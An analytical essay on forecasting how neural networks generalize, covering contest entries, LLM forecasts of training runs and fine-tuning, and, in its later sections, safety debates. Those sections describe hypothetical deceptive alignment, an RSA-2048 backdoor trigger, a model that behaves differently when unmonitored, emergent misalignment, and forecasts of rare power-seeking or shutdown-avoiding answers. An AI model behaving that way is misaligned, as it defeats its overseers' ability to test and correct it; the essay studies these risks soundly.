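In *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) invited anyone to enter a contest called Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning. Entrants submitted a program that took a trained image classifier and its training data and returned a number, which ideally would be larger for networks with a larger generalization gap. All the networks had fitted their training data almost perfectly, yet two with the same architecture could differ by as much as 20 percentage points in test accuracy.

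Entrants could practise on two public collections of networks, and their scores on two hidden collections determined the public leaderboard. Scores on four more hidden collections, which included networks trained on photographs of flowers and pets, determined the final result. Each team could submit only once to this final round, and the programs had no access to the internet. The organisers built the hidden collections from scratch so that nobody could look up the answers. These precautions are worth copying in any later forecasting benchmark. But the entrants' programs examined networks after training, which is much easier than forecasting a result from a description of a run that hasn't started.

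The contest ranked entries only by a version of the conditional test, which measures how much information a submitted number carries about which of two networks has the larger gap. The test ignores the direction of the relationship, so an entry that put every pair of networks in the wrong order would have scored as well as one that put every pair in the right order. This makes some sense for a contest, since anyone can reverse a measure that is reliably wrong, but a theory that consistently predicts the wrong order has still failed.

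The organisers wanted the contest to improve theory, and teams had to explain the motivation for their entries in a paper to be eligible to win. But the organisers also welcomed black-box methods. *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020), by Parth Natekar and Manik Sharma, describes the winning entry, a practical heuristic that combined how tightly the images of each class cluster inside the network with how well the network classifies blends of training images. The runner-up, by Sumukh Aithal and colleagues, measured how much slight changes to the input images alter a network's output.

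Both entries had sensible motivations, and Natekar and Sharma drew theirs from theories of human vision. Neither entry was a generalization bound or derived from one. Both worked partly by making something like a test set out of the training data. If a network has memorized its training images, it will probably do worse on blended or altered versions of them, and that drop is a rough substitute for the drop on new images.

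### Synthetic images and disagreement

Yi Zhang, Arushi Gupta, Nikunj Saunshi and Sanjeev Arora took the idea of a substitute test set further in *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, consists of two networks trained against each other, one to produce synthetic images and the other to distinguish them from real ones. The researchers generated new labelled images with GANs trained on the same images as the classifier, then measured the classifier's error on the new images. This was a good estimate of its error on real test images.

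The result was surprising because GANs are known to miss some of the variety in their training data, so their images might have been expected to make a poor test set. The researchers ran further experiments to find out why the images worked, but they had no theory of when the estimate can be trusted. The method also explains very little about why the classifier generalizes, and it raises the new question of why the GAN's images are good enough to test it.

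Yiding Jiang, Vaishnavh Nagarajan, Christina Baek and Zico Kolter proposed another method in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021). They train the same architecture twice on the same data, with different random choices during training, and count how often the two networks label new images differently. This rate is close to the networks' test error. The method needs new images but not their correct labels.

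Unlike the GAN method, it comes with a theoretical account. For a given image, let p_k be the share of all possible training runs that would produce a network giving it label k. Two random runs disagree about the image with probability

1 − Σ p_k²

and one random run is wrong with probability 1 − p_y, where y is the correct label. Now suppose that the runs taken together are calibrated, so that when 80% of them say "cat", the image really is a cat 80% of the time. Then p_y is on average equal to Σ p_k², and the expected disagreement equals the expected error.

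For example, suppose 80% of runs label each image in a group "cat" and 20% label it "dog". Two runs disagree about an image with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If 80% of the images are cats and the rest are dogs, a random run is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.32. But if only half of them are cats, the error rises to 0.5 while the disagreement stays at 0.32.

The theory therefore implies that the method will underestimate the error when different runs tend to make the same mistakes, as they might on unfamiliar kinds of data. But checking for this requires correct labels, and with enough of them users could measure the error directly. The theory explains why disagreement predicts error, but it assumes that separately trained networks are calibrated together without explaining why, and it doesn't explain why their error is low.

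### Markers of failure and the medical analogy

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, use a comparison with medicine to defend prediction that lacks a full explanation. Doctors used cholesterol to assess the risk of heart disease well before anyone understood the biology connecting them. The researchers propose looking for similar markers in neural networks and argue that these can also suggest where to look for causes.

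One group of researchers wanted to predict out-of-distribution generalization using only measurements on the original kind of data. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, then froze all but the last layer of each network and trained a new last layer to recognize classes the network had never seen. All the networks had fitted their training images almost perfectly and classified 88% to 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but their performance on the new classes varied widely. CIFAR-10 accuracy only weakly predicted which networks would do well on those classes.

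Two geometric markers worked much better. A network represents the images of each class as a cloud of points. Roughly speaking, effective dimension measures how many independent directions the cloud spreads in, and utility is low when training has squeezed the clouds together more than needed. Networks with low values of both did worse on new classes. Chou and colleagues suggest that these networks had become too specialized, like one that recognizes cows by the grass around them.

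They then tried the markers on 20 architectures from a public library, each available with an older and a newer set of trained parameters. The newer sets were more accurate on ImageNet, the collection of photographs used to train them. The researchers predicted which set would do better on nine other image tasks, skipping architectures for which the markers were inconclusive. They were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. They report that choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time.

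The result looks less impressive against a simpler baseline. In the published results, the markers favoured the older parameters for 13 of the 14 architectures. Always choosing the older parameters would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%), so the markers' skill score against that baseline is only about 0.17. Their whole advantage comes from the one architecture for which they favoured the newer parameters, where they were right on eight of nine tasks. The 37% also seems to cover all 20 architectures, including those for which the markers gave no prediction.

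In the researchers' favour, nobody would have had an obvious reason to always choose the older, less accurate set. They got the direction from small experiments on CIFAR-10, and it held for much larger networks that others had trained in many different ways. That is a success for prediction, though 14 architectures are too few to judge how large a success.

The markers also have limits that only further experiments revealed. Ordinary test accuracy predicted performance best when the new data were blurred or noisy versions of the original classes. Untrained networks have a very high effective dimension but generalize badly, so a high value is a good sign only among networks that have learned their task.

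Medicine also shows the danger of treating a marker as a cause. People with more HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks, so drug companies developed drugs to raise it. In a large trial, the drug torcetrapib raised HDL sharply, but more of the patients who took it died. Chou and colleagues suggest that developers might use their markers to guide training. Rewarding networks for a high effective dimension could run into Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once it becomes a target. It would also be a good test of causation. If the networks didn't get better at learning new classes, effective dimension would be a symptom of good generalization, not a cause.

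## Language models that forecast training runs and fine-tuning results

The programs in the 2020 contest examined networks that had already finished training. A language model can read an experiment's code, settings and written description, so it can make a forecast during a run or before it starts. Several research groups have tested the accuracy of these forecasts. A good score is evidence of understanding only if the test required understanding, so it matters what knowledge each test required.

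### Continuing a curve

In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, the forecaster continues a run from its first 20%. The researchers compared 11 language models with methods that use only the numbers in the curve, without the learning rate, the model's size or its training task. The best of those methods in the main comparison was LC-PFN, a small neural network that its developers trained on artificial learning curves. The table gives skill scores for LC-PFN, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic.

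| Forecaster | Information | Loss curves | Reward curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC-PFN | Curve only | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Curve only | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Curve, settings, description, code | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Curve only | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Curve, settings, description, code | 0.65 | 0.43 |

On loss curves, the best language model with full information scored 0.66, and its difference from LC-PFN could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5 did better than that when it saw only the curve. Forecasting a smooth loss curve therefore seems to be mostly extrapolation, and knowing about the experiment adds little.

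The language models were clearly ahead on reward curves from reinforcement learning, which are much noisier. But Claude Opus 5 had about two thirds of its lead over LC-PFN when it saw only the curve, and the other third came from reading about the experiment.

To test how the models used this extra information, the researchers replaced each run's settings, description and code with those of a different run from the same source. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol and a related model, GPT-5.6 Luna, hardly changed on the 100 pretraining and fine-tuning runs in this test. If the models had been using the learning rate and model size to work out the shape of the curve, the wrong values should have made their forecasts worse. The models seem to have used the information mainly to identify the kind of run.

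The one exception was pretraining runs where learning-rate warm-up filled at least half of the visible curve. On those runs, the extra information cut Claude Opus 5's error by 36%, whereas on the other pretraining runs it raised the error by 32%. The early curve can be a poor guide to what follows while the learning rate is still warming up, so we would expect this pattern if the model's forecasts took warm-up into account. However, the runs with long warm-ups came mostly from the same sources, so something else about those sources may explain the difference.

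Examples of similar runs helped more consistently than descriptions. When the researchers added the complete curves of three related runs to the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves fell by 39%. But a purely numerical curve fitter given the same three runs and a numerical summary of the settings did about as well, with a skill of 0.82 compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.80. On 129 newer runs, the most accurate forecaster was an average of 500 decision trees fitted to past runs. It scored 0.76, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 0.74.

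### Matching settings to curves

Because a model can score well on the main task by extrapolating, Zhao and colleagues designed a second task to test knowledge of training dynamics, meaning how settings such as the learning rate shape a curve. The model receives the curves of two runs from the same sweep (a set of runs in which researchers vary a few settings) and the settings of both runs, without the runs' names. It must match each curve to its settings. This task requires no extrapolation, and random guessing is right half the time.

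Five of the nine language models tested were right on 82% to 86% of the pairs, averaged over pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and three were at chance. On pretraining, the best language model got 84%, while a simple statistical formula fitted to other runs, using only the differences in settings, got 68%. The best models' predictions therefore reflect something about training that a simple formula doesn't capture.

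The researchers then checked whether this knowledge affects the models' forecasts. They gave a model the first 20% of each curve and asked it to forecast the rest twice, once with the right settings and once with the other run's settings. If the model uses the settings properly, its forecasts should usually be closer to the real curves when the settings are right. The researchers therefore counted the assignment of settings to curves that gave the closer forecasts as the model's implied match. These matches were right 49% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 47% for Claude Opus 5, both near chance.

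When GPT-5.6 Sol had part of a curve to continue, its forecasts barely changed with the settings. On pretraining and fine-tuning runs, swapping the settings moved its forecasts by only 14% of the distance between the two curves. For example, if one run ended at a loss of 2.6 and the other at 3.0, the forecast would shift by about 0.06. When the model had no part of either curve, the same swap moved its forecasts by 106% of the distance. Its implied matches also improved, from 50% to 64% correct, on the pairs where the researchers could compare both conditions. The model had learned something about how the settings affect the curves, but it mostly didn't use this when it had a curve to continue.

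This could be partly sensible. The first 20% of a run already reflects the learning rate and model size, so a good forecaster might give more weight to the curve than to the settings. The matching task is also easier in one respect, because the language model sees both curves in full. A person could match many pairs with one rule, such as that larger models reach a lower loss. When the runs differed in model size, the language models were right at least 96% of the time.

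Two further results suggest that the knowledge is shallow. On pretraining pairs, no model chose correctly in both presentation orders more than about 65% of the time. With four options instead of two, the best result was 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models probably compare two candidates instead of judging whether one setting fits one curve. Someone can know that a higher learning rate produces the noisier of two curves without knowing what either curve should look like.

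Two tests of the same models gave very different results. A model can forecast loss curves well without using what it has learned about training, and it can also have learned things that its forecasts don't reflect. A benchmark that reported only the forecasting score would miss both possibilities, which is why the difference between the tests is the important result for measuring understanding.

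### A change that the early curve doesn't show

A forecaster can't extrapolate the effect of a code change from the part of a training curve that comes before it. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained 72 small language models in 36 pairs that differed only in such a change. In one run of each pair, the change froze the embeddings, the parameters that turn each token into a list of numbers, after the part of the curve that the forecaster could see. Picking the run that was ahead at the 20% mark was right for 46% of the pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were right for all 36 pairs with a description of the change, but for only about 43% and 44% without one.

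The score of 36 out of 36 is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems, because all 36 pairs tested the same fact, that freezing the embeddings partway through training makes the final loss worse. A rule that always picks the run without the described change also gets every pair right. The effect was also large. Freezing raised the loss by 0.116, while the standard deviation between runs that differed only in their random seed was 0.006. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecast of 0.098 for the size of the effect is better evidence, although it is only one number.

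Other pairs differed in the length of the cooldown, the final period in which the learning rate falls. Neither a longer nor a shorter cooldown is obviously worse to someone who doesn't know how cooldowns work, and the results were more mixed. Claude Opus 5 was right for 73% of these 33 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol was right for 45%, the same accuracy as picking the current leader.

No forecaster reliably predicted which runs would fail, for example through a collapse in reward. The researchers took 100 runs that failed and 200 similar ones that didn't. When the failure was 2% of the planned training away, the best-known language models rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one about 73% of the time. At 10% away, this fell to between 61% and 67%. In a more realistic test, each method checked the runs at several points and could raise a false alarm on one healthy run in five. GPT-5.6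 Sol caught 36% of the failures and a set of decision trees caught 41%. One simple threshold caught 51%, but it used the same measurement that the researchers had used to label many of the failures.

Developers would most like to forecast failures, but the curve may not contain the evidence needed to predict them. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at the data, the model's outputs and its internal measurements. If they are right, the low scores reflect missing information as well as a lack of understanding.

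### Predicting the effect of an idea

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, left out the early curve. They started with working programs for eight machine-learning competitions, such as identifying dog breeds in photographs or predicting taxi fares. Language models proposed changes to these programs, then wrote the code and ran it. For example, one starting program classified texts by their words and had a loss of 0.432. A model proposed training a second classifier and averaging its answers with the first one's, which reduced the loss to 0.361.

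In half of the cases, the researchers asked for ideas that would improve the score, and in the other half they asked for plausible ideas that would worsen it. They got 288 ideas and could analyse 269 of them. They gave five language models the task, the current code and its score, the idea and the exact code change, and had each model predict the new score. To combine results across tasks, they divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the actual changes on that task.

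| Model | R² | Slope of predicted on actual change | Slope of actual on predicted change | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 69% |

R² here is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual changes, so it doesn't penalize forecasts that are consistently too large or too small. An R² that did penalize them would be about 0.46 for Claude Opus 5.5, assuming the model's average error is close to zero.

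Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large effects, because the slope in the third column is always below 1. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Claude Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2. But a forecaster who can't tell in advance which ideas will have the largest effects should predict smaller effects for those ideas than they turn out to have, so a slope below 1 doesn't show that the model was too cautious.

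We can judge whether the forecasts were too cautious by how much the actual change increased with each extra unit of predicted change. The fourth column gives this slope, which is R² divided by the slope in the third column. For Claude Opus 5.5, each extra unit of predicted improvement corresponded to only about 0.8 units of actual improvement. All five models had slopes below 1, which means their forecasts were too extreme rather than too cautious.

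Doing well on this test requires practical knowledge of machine learning, such as knowing that averaging two different classifiers usually helps. Knowing the particular task may also help. Claude Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments but 0.39 on dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. All eight tasks are past public competitions, so the models' training data may include accounts of what worked for earlier entrants.

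They probably weren't relying only on memory, though. Claude Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 when the researchers had it reason more before answering, and the three strongest models did worse when they were given the idea without the code. Most of these differences were within the margin of error, but they suggest that working through the details of a change can improve a forecast, at least for strong models.

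### Comparison with human experts

Asking people who know the field to make the same forecast is one way to judge how hard it is. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from published papers, such as two ways of getting around a model's safety training. The forecaster reads a description of both methods and predicts which one did better on most of the paper's tests. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool that found and summarized earlier papers. They then tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method was newer than the model's training data.

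The fine-tuned system was right 77% of the time. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time, even with the same search tool, and other leading models of the time scored about the same. The researchers asked about each pair twice, in opposite orders, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. A model that guessed afresh each time would score only 25%, so the models without fine-tuning may have been slightly better at predicting results than these figures suggest.

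Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing also judged 45 of the pairs, with five researchers on each topic. Each group's majority view was right for 48.9% of the pairs (22 of 45), while the fine-tuned system was right for 64.4% (29). Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the human result to 60.0% (27), but this overstates the experts' accuracy because they were selected by their scores on the same questions.

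A gap of seven pairs out of 45 is only about one and a half times its standard error if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. The experts also spent about nine minutes on each pair, and the tool let the system consult many more papers than they could have read in that time. So we can't tell from this comparison whether the system is better than experts, but it does suggest that expertise isn't enough to forecast such results well. That is a reason not to use forecasts as the only test of understanding, unless we want to say that these researchers don't understand their own fields. Some of them may not, but the results may also depend on details that a short description leaves out.

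The system might also have relied on a shortcut. Papers usually report that their new method beats the old ones, so a forecaster could do well by picking the newer method. Wen and colleagues checked this and found that the system was about as accurate when the newer method had lost. They also used a language model to suggest other shortcuts and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when the shortcut pointed to the right answer and 68.5% when it didn't. It wasn't relying completely on any one of these shortcuts, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out misleading cues.

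They also tested the system on 33 pairs, each comparing a new, unpublished idea from a study with an existing method, and it was right for 21 of them (63.6%). If most of the new ideas had failed, a forecaster could have beaten 50% by always choosing the existing method.

Later work suggests that fine-tuning matters more than model size. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models fine-tuned on past results match or beat much larger ones at a similar task. Its data came from public leaderboards for language tasks, which may contain errors.

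### A model that forecasts its own fine-tuning

None of these tests involves predicting how a model will behave out of distribution after fine-tuning. A research project in the Fellows Program at the AI company Anthropic trained models to make this prediction about themselves.

The simplest method would be to put some of the fine-tuning examples in the model's prompt and see how it answers a question on another subject. Language models often pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, so this might imitate fine-tuning cheaply. But it fails for emergent misalignment, which appears after fine-tuning on bad examples and not after reading them in a prompt. The researchers therefore trained the model to make the imitation accurate:

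1. They chose two subjects, such as career advice and financial advice.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on bad career advice.
3. They asked this copy financial questions and recorded its answers. Asked how much to invest, for example, it might recommend putting everything into the stock market.
4. They showed the original model a few of the career examples and the same financial question, and trained it to give the answer that the fine-tuned copy had given.
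5. They repeated this for 2,500 pairs of subjects, drawn from 50 different ones.

The researchers then tested the model on pairs in which one or both subjects were new to it. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how evil it was, and the researchers compared these scores with those of copies they had actually fine-tuned.

The baselines were well chosen. One was the original model with the same prompt but without the special training. Two others used shuffled real answers from fine-tuned copies. One shuffle kept the answers matched to the subject of the questions but not to the dataset the copy had trained on, and the other kept them matched to the dataset but not the subject. A forecaster that can't beat both shuffled baselines may have learned only that some subjects produce worse answers, or that some datasets do more damage, without learning how the two interact.

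A model with 4 billion parameters beat all three baselines, but one with 0.5 billion did worse than the shuffled answers. For the smaller model, the choice of fine-tuning data made almost no difference to the real results, so there was little to forecast.

The larger model may not have needed much knowledge to succeed. All the subjects involved bad advice, and someone who has seen a few cases of emergent misalignment can guess that bad advice on one subject leads to bad advice on others. The researchers acknowledge this weakness, and they didn't compare the model with human forecasters.

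They next tried trivial preferences and beliefs, hoping that any effect of one on another would be hard to guess. The method did fairly well on a model with 14 billion parameters, but many of the real effects were still predictable. For example, a model trained to want to be an artist said it handles stress with creative activities. In a less obvious example, they fine-tuned a model on answers that included "Danzig", the former German name of the Polish city of Gdańsk. When asked which country suffers most from aggression and which is too aggressive, the fine-tuned model answered "Poland" and "German". The forecasting model, trained on unrelated pairs of subjects, predicted Belgium and Montenegro.

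The researchers wanted to test forecasts of generalization that people would find surprising, so they needed fine-tuned models that showed it. They tried to reproduce nine published cases and built several new datasets, including some about historical figures and some about broad personalities. None of these produced a surprising result in models of up to 14 billion parameters, so the researchers could not run the test. They suspect that the models were too small, since the published cases involved much larger ones.

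The most important question is therefore still open. A forecaster can look excellent on cases that follow a known pattern, and testing it on surprising cases requires finding some first. One possible advantage over a human forecaster is that the model might use information about itself that nobody else has. Training a different model on the same pairs would help show whether it does. If the other model forecast equally well, self-knowledge would not be needed to explain the result.

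### Whose understanding a forecast shows

A language model can forecast training runs well without helping the people who build or use it understand generalization. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts to choose one run to continue from each of ten sets of pretraining runs. On average, the gap between the chosen run's final loss and the best in its set was within 1% of the set's range. This took 33.5% to 42.6% less training than reaching the same quality by continuing the early leaders. A developer could use such forecasts, which are sometimes wrong, to save that much training without learning why any of the chosen runs did well.

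Zhao and colleagues distinguish describing a part of the training process, implementing it and anticipating its effect on a run, and they use forecasting to test the last of these. That is a reasonable thing to test, but their main score can't establish whether a language model understands training. Decision trees scored slightly higher than both leading language models on the newer runs, and few people would say that decision trees understand training.

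The better evidence comes from tests in which the researchers changed one thing and checked whether the forecasts changed correctly. They did for the described code change, but when the models had a curve to continue, the settings had little effect on the forecasts. If understanding means knowing what would have happened under different conditions, the models have some understanding of training, but it is patchy and their forecasts don't always reflect it.

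Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before choosing between two methods, training it on examples of its own reasoning that had led to correct answers. It scored 48%, compared with 77% when they trained it on the answers alone. They suspect that the reasoning was often unsound even when the answer was right. Their best forecaster gives no reasons, and they describe it as a black box.

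Researchers can still learn about training from a forecaster even when they can't interpret how it works. If it forecasts well from a description of the data alone, that description contains enough information to predict the result.

A benchmark meant to measure human understanding would need to test people. Researchers could study a model's forecasts and the results of some runs, then forecast new runs without its help. If the experts who got 49% of the pairs right studied the system's answers to other pairs and then got 65% of a new set right on their own, that would be good evidence that they had learned something they could use. If their accuracy didn't change, the model might still be a useful tool, but its score wouldn't measure how well the field understands generalization.

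Using language models for this purpose is also circular. The forecaster is itself a trained neural network, and developers will most want its help with kinds of training that differ from its examples. To know how far to trust its forecasts in those cases, they would need to know how the forecaster generalizes out of distribution.

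## Whether success on tested cases carries over to untested ones

We can score a forecast only after observing the outcome. For most training runs, anyone who can afford the run can measure the result. But developers can't safely test some of the outcomes that matter most. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model that manages a company's servers would take them over if it could get away with it. Giving the model a real opportunity is dangerous, and a model that recognizes a fake one may behave well only because it knows it is being tested. A forecaster could have an excellent record on everything people can safely test and still be wrong about this case.

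### Hubinger's objection

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in March 2023 in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*. He wanted safety standards to check how a model behaves and also whether its developers understand what kind of model they have and why training produced it. He considered testing that understanding with forecasts of generalization. He saw the appeal, since whether a model will turn on its developers is a question about generalization, but he doubted it would work.

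Nobody has shown that people who forecast well on cases they can check also forecast well on cases they can't. Hubinger's extreme example of a case they can't check uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. A model could behave well on every input except one that contains those primes, which it could recognize by multiplying them. Testers can't write that input, so they would never see the bad behaviour. In a less artificial example, a model might behave well until it saw convincing evidence that its developers could no longer control it.

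He also doubted that good forecasts require the relevant kind of understanding. Pretraining makes a language model good at predicting web text, so someone who wanted to predict its outputs could study web text and practise guessing the next word, which would teach them a lot about the internet but little about the network. A developer free to use any method could also make a forecast without gaining any insight, by training a similar model and watching what it does.

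Rules can partly address that last problem. Chan suggests limiting the forecaster's time, computing power and access to the model, or describing only some of the tests in advance, though he warns that such strict limits could make even a well-understood model impossible to predict. But rules don't help with transfer. Chan accepts that understanding how a model generalizes in one use may not carry over to another, so he suggests testing forecasters directly on high-stakes uses. For example, if a developer has tested whether its model can help make certain chemical weapons, forecasters could predict whether it can help make others. This brings the tested cases closer to the dangerous ones, but only for dangers that someone can test.

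The objection is weaker for forecasts of what a model can do. Hubinger thinks ordinary behavioural tests are probably good enough for abilities, because developers can fine-tune a model on a task, and the model would have great difficulty hiding its ability during that training. A model could fake good intentions much more easily, so in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, a follow-up from July 2023, he requires understanding only for tests of whether a model is aligned.

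He admitted that he didn't know how to measure understanding either. He suggested requiring developers to explain each failure after it happens, but this is a form of accommodation and shares its weaknesses. He also suggested asking whether developers can get rid of a behaviour purely by removing training data. To succeed, they would have to know which examples caused it. This is also a forecasting test, since the developers are predicting that training without those examples will produce a model without the behaviour.

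### Turner's proposal

In June 2023 Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, proposed a much stricter forecasting test. A government would give a model's developer hundreds of varied, unseen prompts. The developer would then predict the model's next-token probabilities for each prompt without running the model. For "In the year 2042, humans finally", the developer might predict 4% for "unlocked" and 1.5% for "achieved". To pass, the developer would have to keep the average error in the logarithms of these probabilities below a fixed limit. Developers could use other AI systems to help only if they could predict those systems equally well. This rule is meant to stop them from training a similar model and observing its outputs.

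Turner thought that studying the statistics of text would get a developer part of the way, but that getting below a certain error would require modeling what happens inside the network. For example, if text statistics suggest 6% for "unlocked" and the model gives 4%, the difference comes from something about this particular model. He doubted that anyone could pass soon, even for a language model with two layers and 6.3 million parameters.

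Hubinger replied with a thought experiment about an extremely capable model that has some unrelated goal and predicts text only because doing so serves that goal for now. On every test prompt, its outputs are close to the best possible predictions of web text. The developers' best strategy for predicting those outputs is therefore to become good at predicting web text, and the details of the model make no difference. When the model later sees a good opportunity to act against the developers, it takes it, and their success in the test would have given them no warning.

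Turner answered that he meant the models he expected developers to build, not the worst ones imaginable. Under his proposal, developers would start with smaller models and have to predict each one before training a larger one. He also suspected that exact probabilities would reveal something about the internals of even a deceptive model, though he was unsure how much. But he agreed that passing the test wouldn't be enough to call a model safe. On 26 June he edited the post to withdraw the claim that it would be, and kept the test as one of several that developers should face. In March 2024 he disowned the post because he had stopped believing in deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might behave well during training in order to pursue other goals later.

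The exchange therefore never settled Turner's original claim that sufficiently accurate prediction requires modelling the network's internals. A rough count gives some reason to doubt it. With 300 prompts and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the developer has to predict 15 million probabilities. A model with 70 billion parameters has thousands of times as many adjustable numbers, which means many different settings could produce the same probabilities for all 300 prompts. Training doesn't arrive at a setting at random, however, so a developer who passed might still have learned something about the one the model ended up with. One suggestion in the discussion under Turner's post was to have the developer predict the model's outputs after somebody had altered its internals, for example by switching off one component. That test would be more demanding because knowing about web text would help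 little.

### Two networks that pass the same tests

Evidence underdetermines an explanation when it fits a rival explanation equally well. Suppose a company trains a small network to decide whether an AI assistant should ask permission before deleting a file. The input x₁ is 1 if the file is important and 0 otherwise, and the input x₂ is 1 if someone monitors the folder and 0 otherwise. An output of 1 means "ask" and 0 means "delete". In the training data, all the important files are in monitored folders and all the others are in unmonitored ones. Network A outputs x₁ and network B outputs x₂.

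| File | In the training data? | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important, monitored | Yes | Ask | Ask |
| Unimportant, unmonitored | Yes | Delete | Delete |
| Important, unmonitored | No | Ask | Delete |
| Unimportant, monitored | No | Delete | Ask |

Both networks have zero training loss and make no mistakes on new data of the same kind. A forecaster who mistakes the company's network B for network A will have a perfect record until an important file appears in an unmonitored folder.

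Here a tester could try all four inputs. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, so the tester has to guess which ones will distinguish the rival explanations. Sometimes the tester can't create the inputs needed. If x₂ meant "someone will find out what I did", it would be 1 in every test, because the tester always finds out. To imitate the case where x₂ is 0, the tester would have to mislead the model into thinking no one would find out, and a capable model might not believe it.

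*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) makes a general argument from cases like this. Most methods for making AI systems behave well, such as fine-tuning on answers that people prefer, work by changing the training data. The data shape the network's internal structure, which determines how the network behaves on new inputs. As in the file example, the developer can't tell from good results on the data which structure training has produced.

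They add that training may go wrong even when the data do single out the right behaviour. According to singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how learning systems trade accuracy against complexity, a simple solution that makes some mistakes can beat a complicated one that makes none when there is too little data. Judging whether a file is important is much harder than checking whether someone monitors the folder, so a few training examples of important files in unmonitored folders might not be enough for training to produce network A.

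Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that making AI systems safe requires understanding how data shape structure and how structure shapes generalization. They use the history of steam engines to answer the objection that trial and error has worked well so far. Engineers built steam engines for a long time without a theory of heat, but as pressures and temperatures rose, people died in accidents, and safe operation came to depend on thermodynamics. The comparison is fair, but engineers could test a boiler's strength with little danger by filling it with cold water and pumping it well above its working pressure. AI developers may have no such safe substitute for real conditions, and theory matters most when there is none.

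Underdetermination is also a problem for people who don't rely on forecasts. They still have to infer how a network will behave in an untested case, whether from theory or from studying its internals, though they may have better evidence. In the file example, looking at the two weights would show which network the company had.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see in tests

Whether forecasts carry over to untested cases is partly an empirical question, and the best evidence comes from forecasts of how often a finished model will misbehave, which are easier to check than forecasts of training outcomes. A company might test a model on a few thousand queries before releasing it to answer billions, so some failures will first appear after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic for predicting such failures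 from tests in which none occurred.

The method relies on the fact that a model's answers vary. For each test query, the researchers estimate the probability that an answer will show the bad behaviour. It is often tiny but not zero. They take the ten queries with the highest scores, fit a straight line to a transformed version of their probabilities, and extend the line to larger numbers of queries. If p is the probability for the worst query among n, the line implies

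−log p = C/n^k

where C and k are constants from the fit. Each tenfold increase in n therefore shrinks the logarithm by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in a hundred has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The forecast for the worst query in 10,000 is 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 1 in 32,000, and for the worst in 100,000 it is about 1 in 2,400. A tester who saw one answer to each of the first thousand queries would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

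The researchers tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these tests, they forecast the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, they came that close 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If those two figures describe the same forecasts, the ones that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. In many of these misses, both the forecast and the true probability were probably negligible, because the average error in the probabilities themselves was always below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared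 with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

They also gave a model system prompts (standing instructions from whoever deploys it) and asked it multiple-choice questions, some of whose answers involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in the forecast of the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But in many cases the model had already favoured the bad answer during the test. Where it hadn't, which is when a developer would need a forecast, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively, so most of the advantage disappeared.

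These results count against the strongest version of Hubinger's worry about transfer, since people can forecast some failures they have never seen. But they also support his view that forecasting doesn't require the relevant understanding. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples, provides the reason to expect a straight line, and that reason doesn't depend on how the network works.

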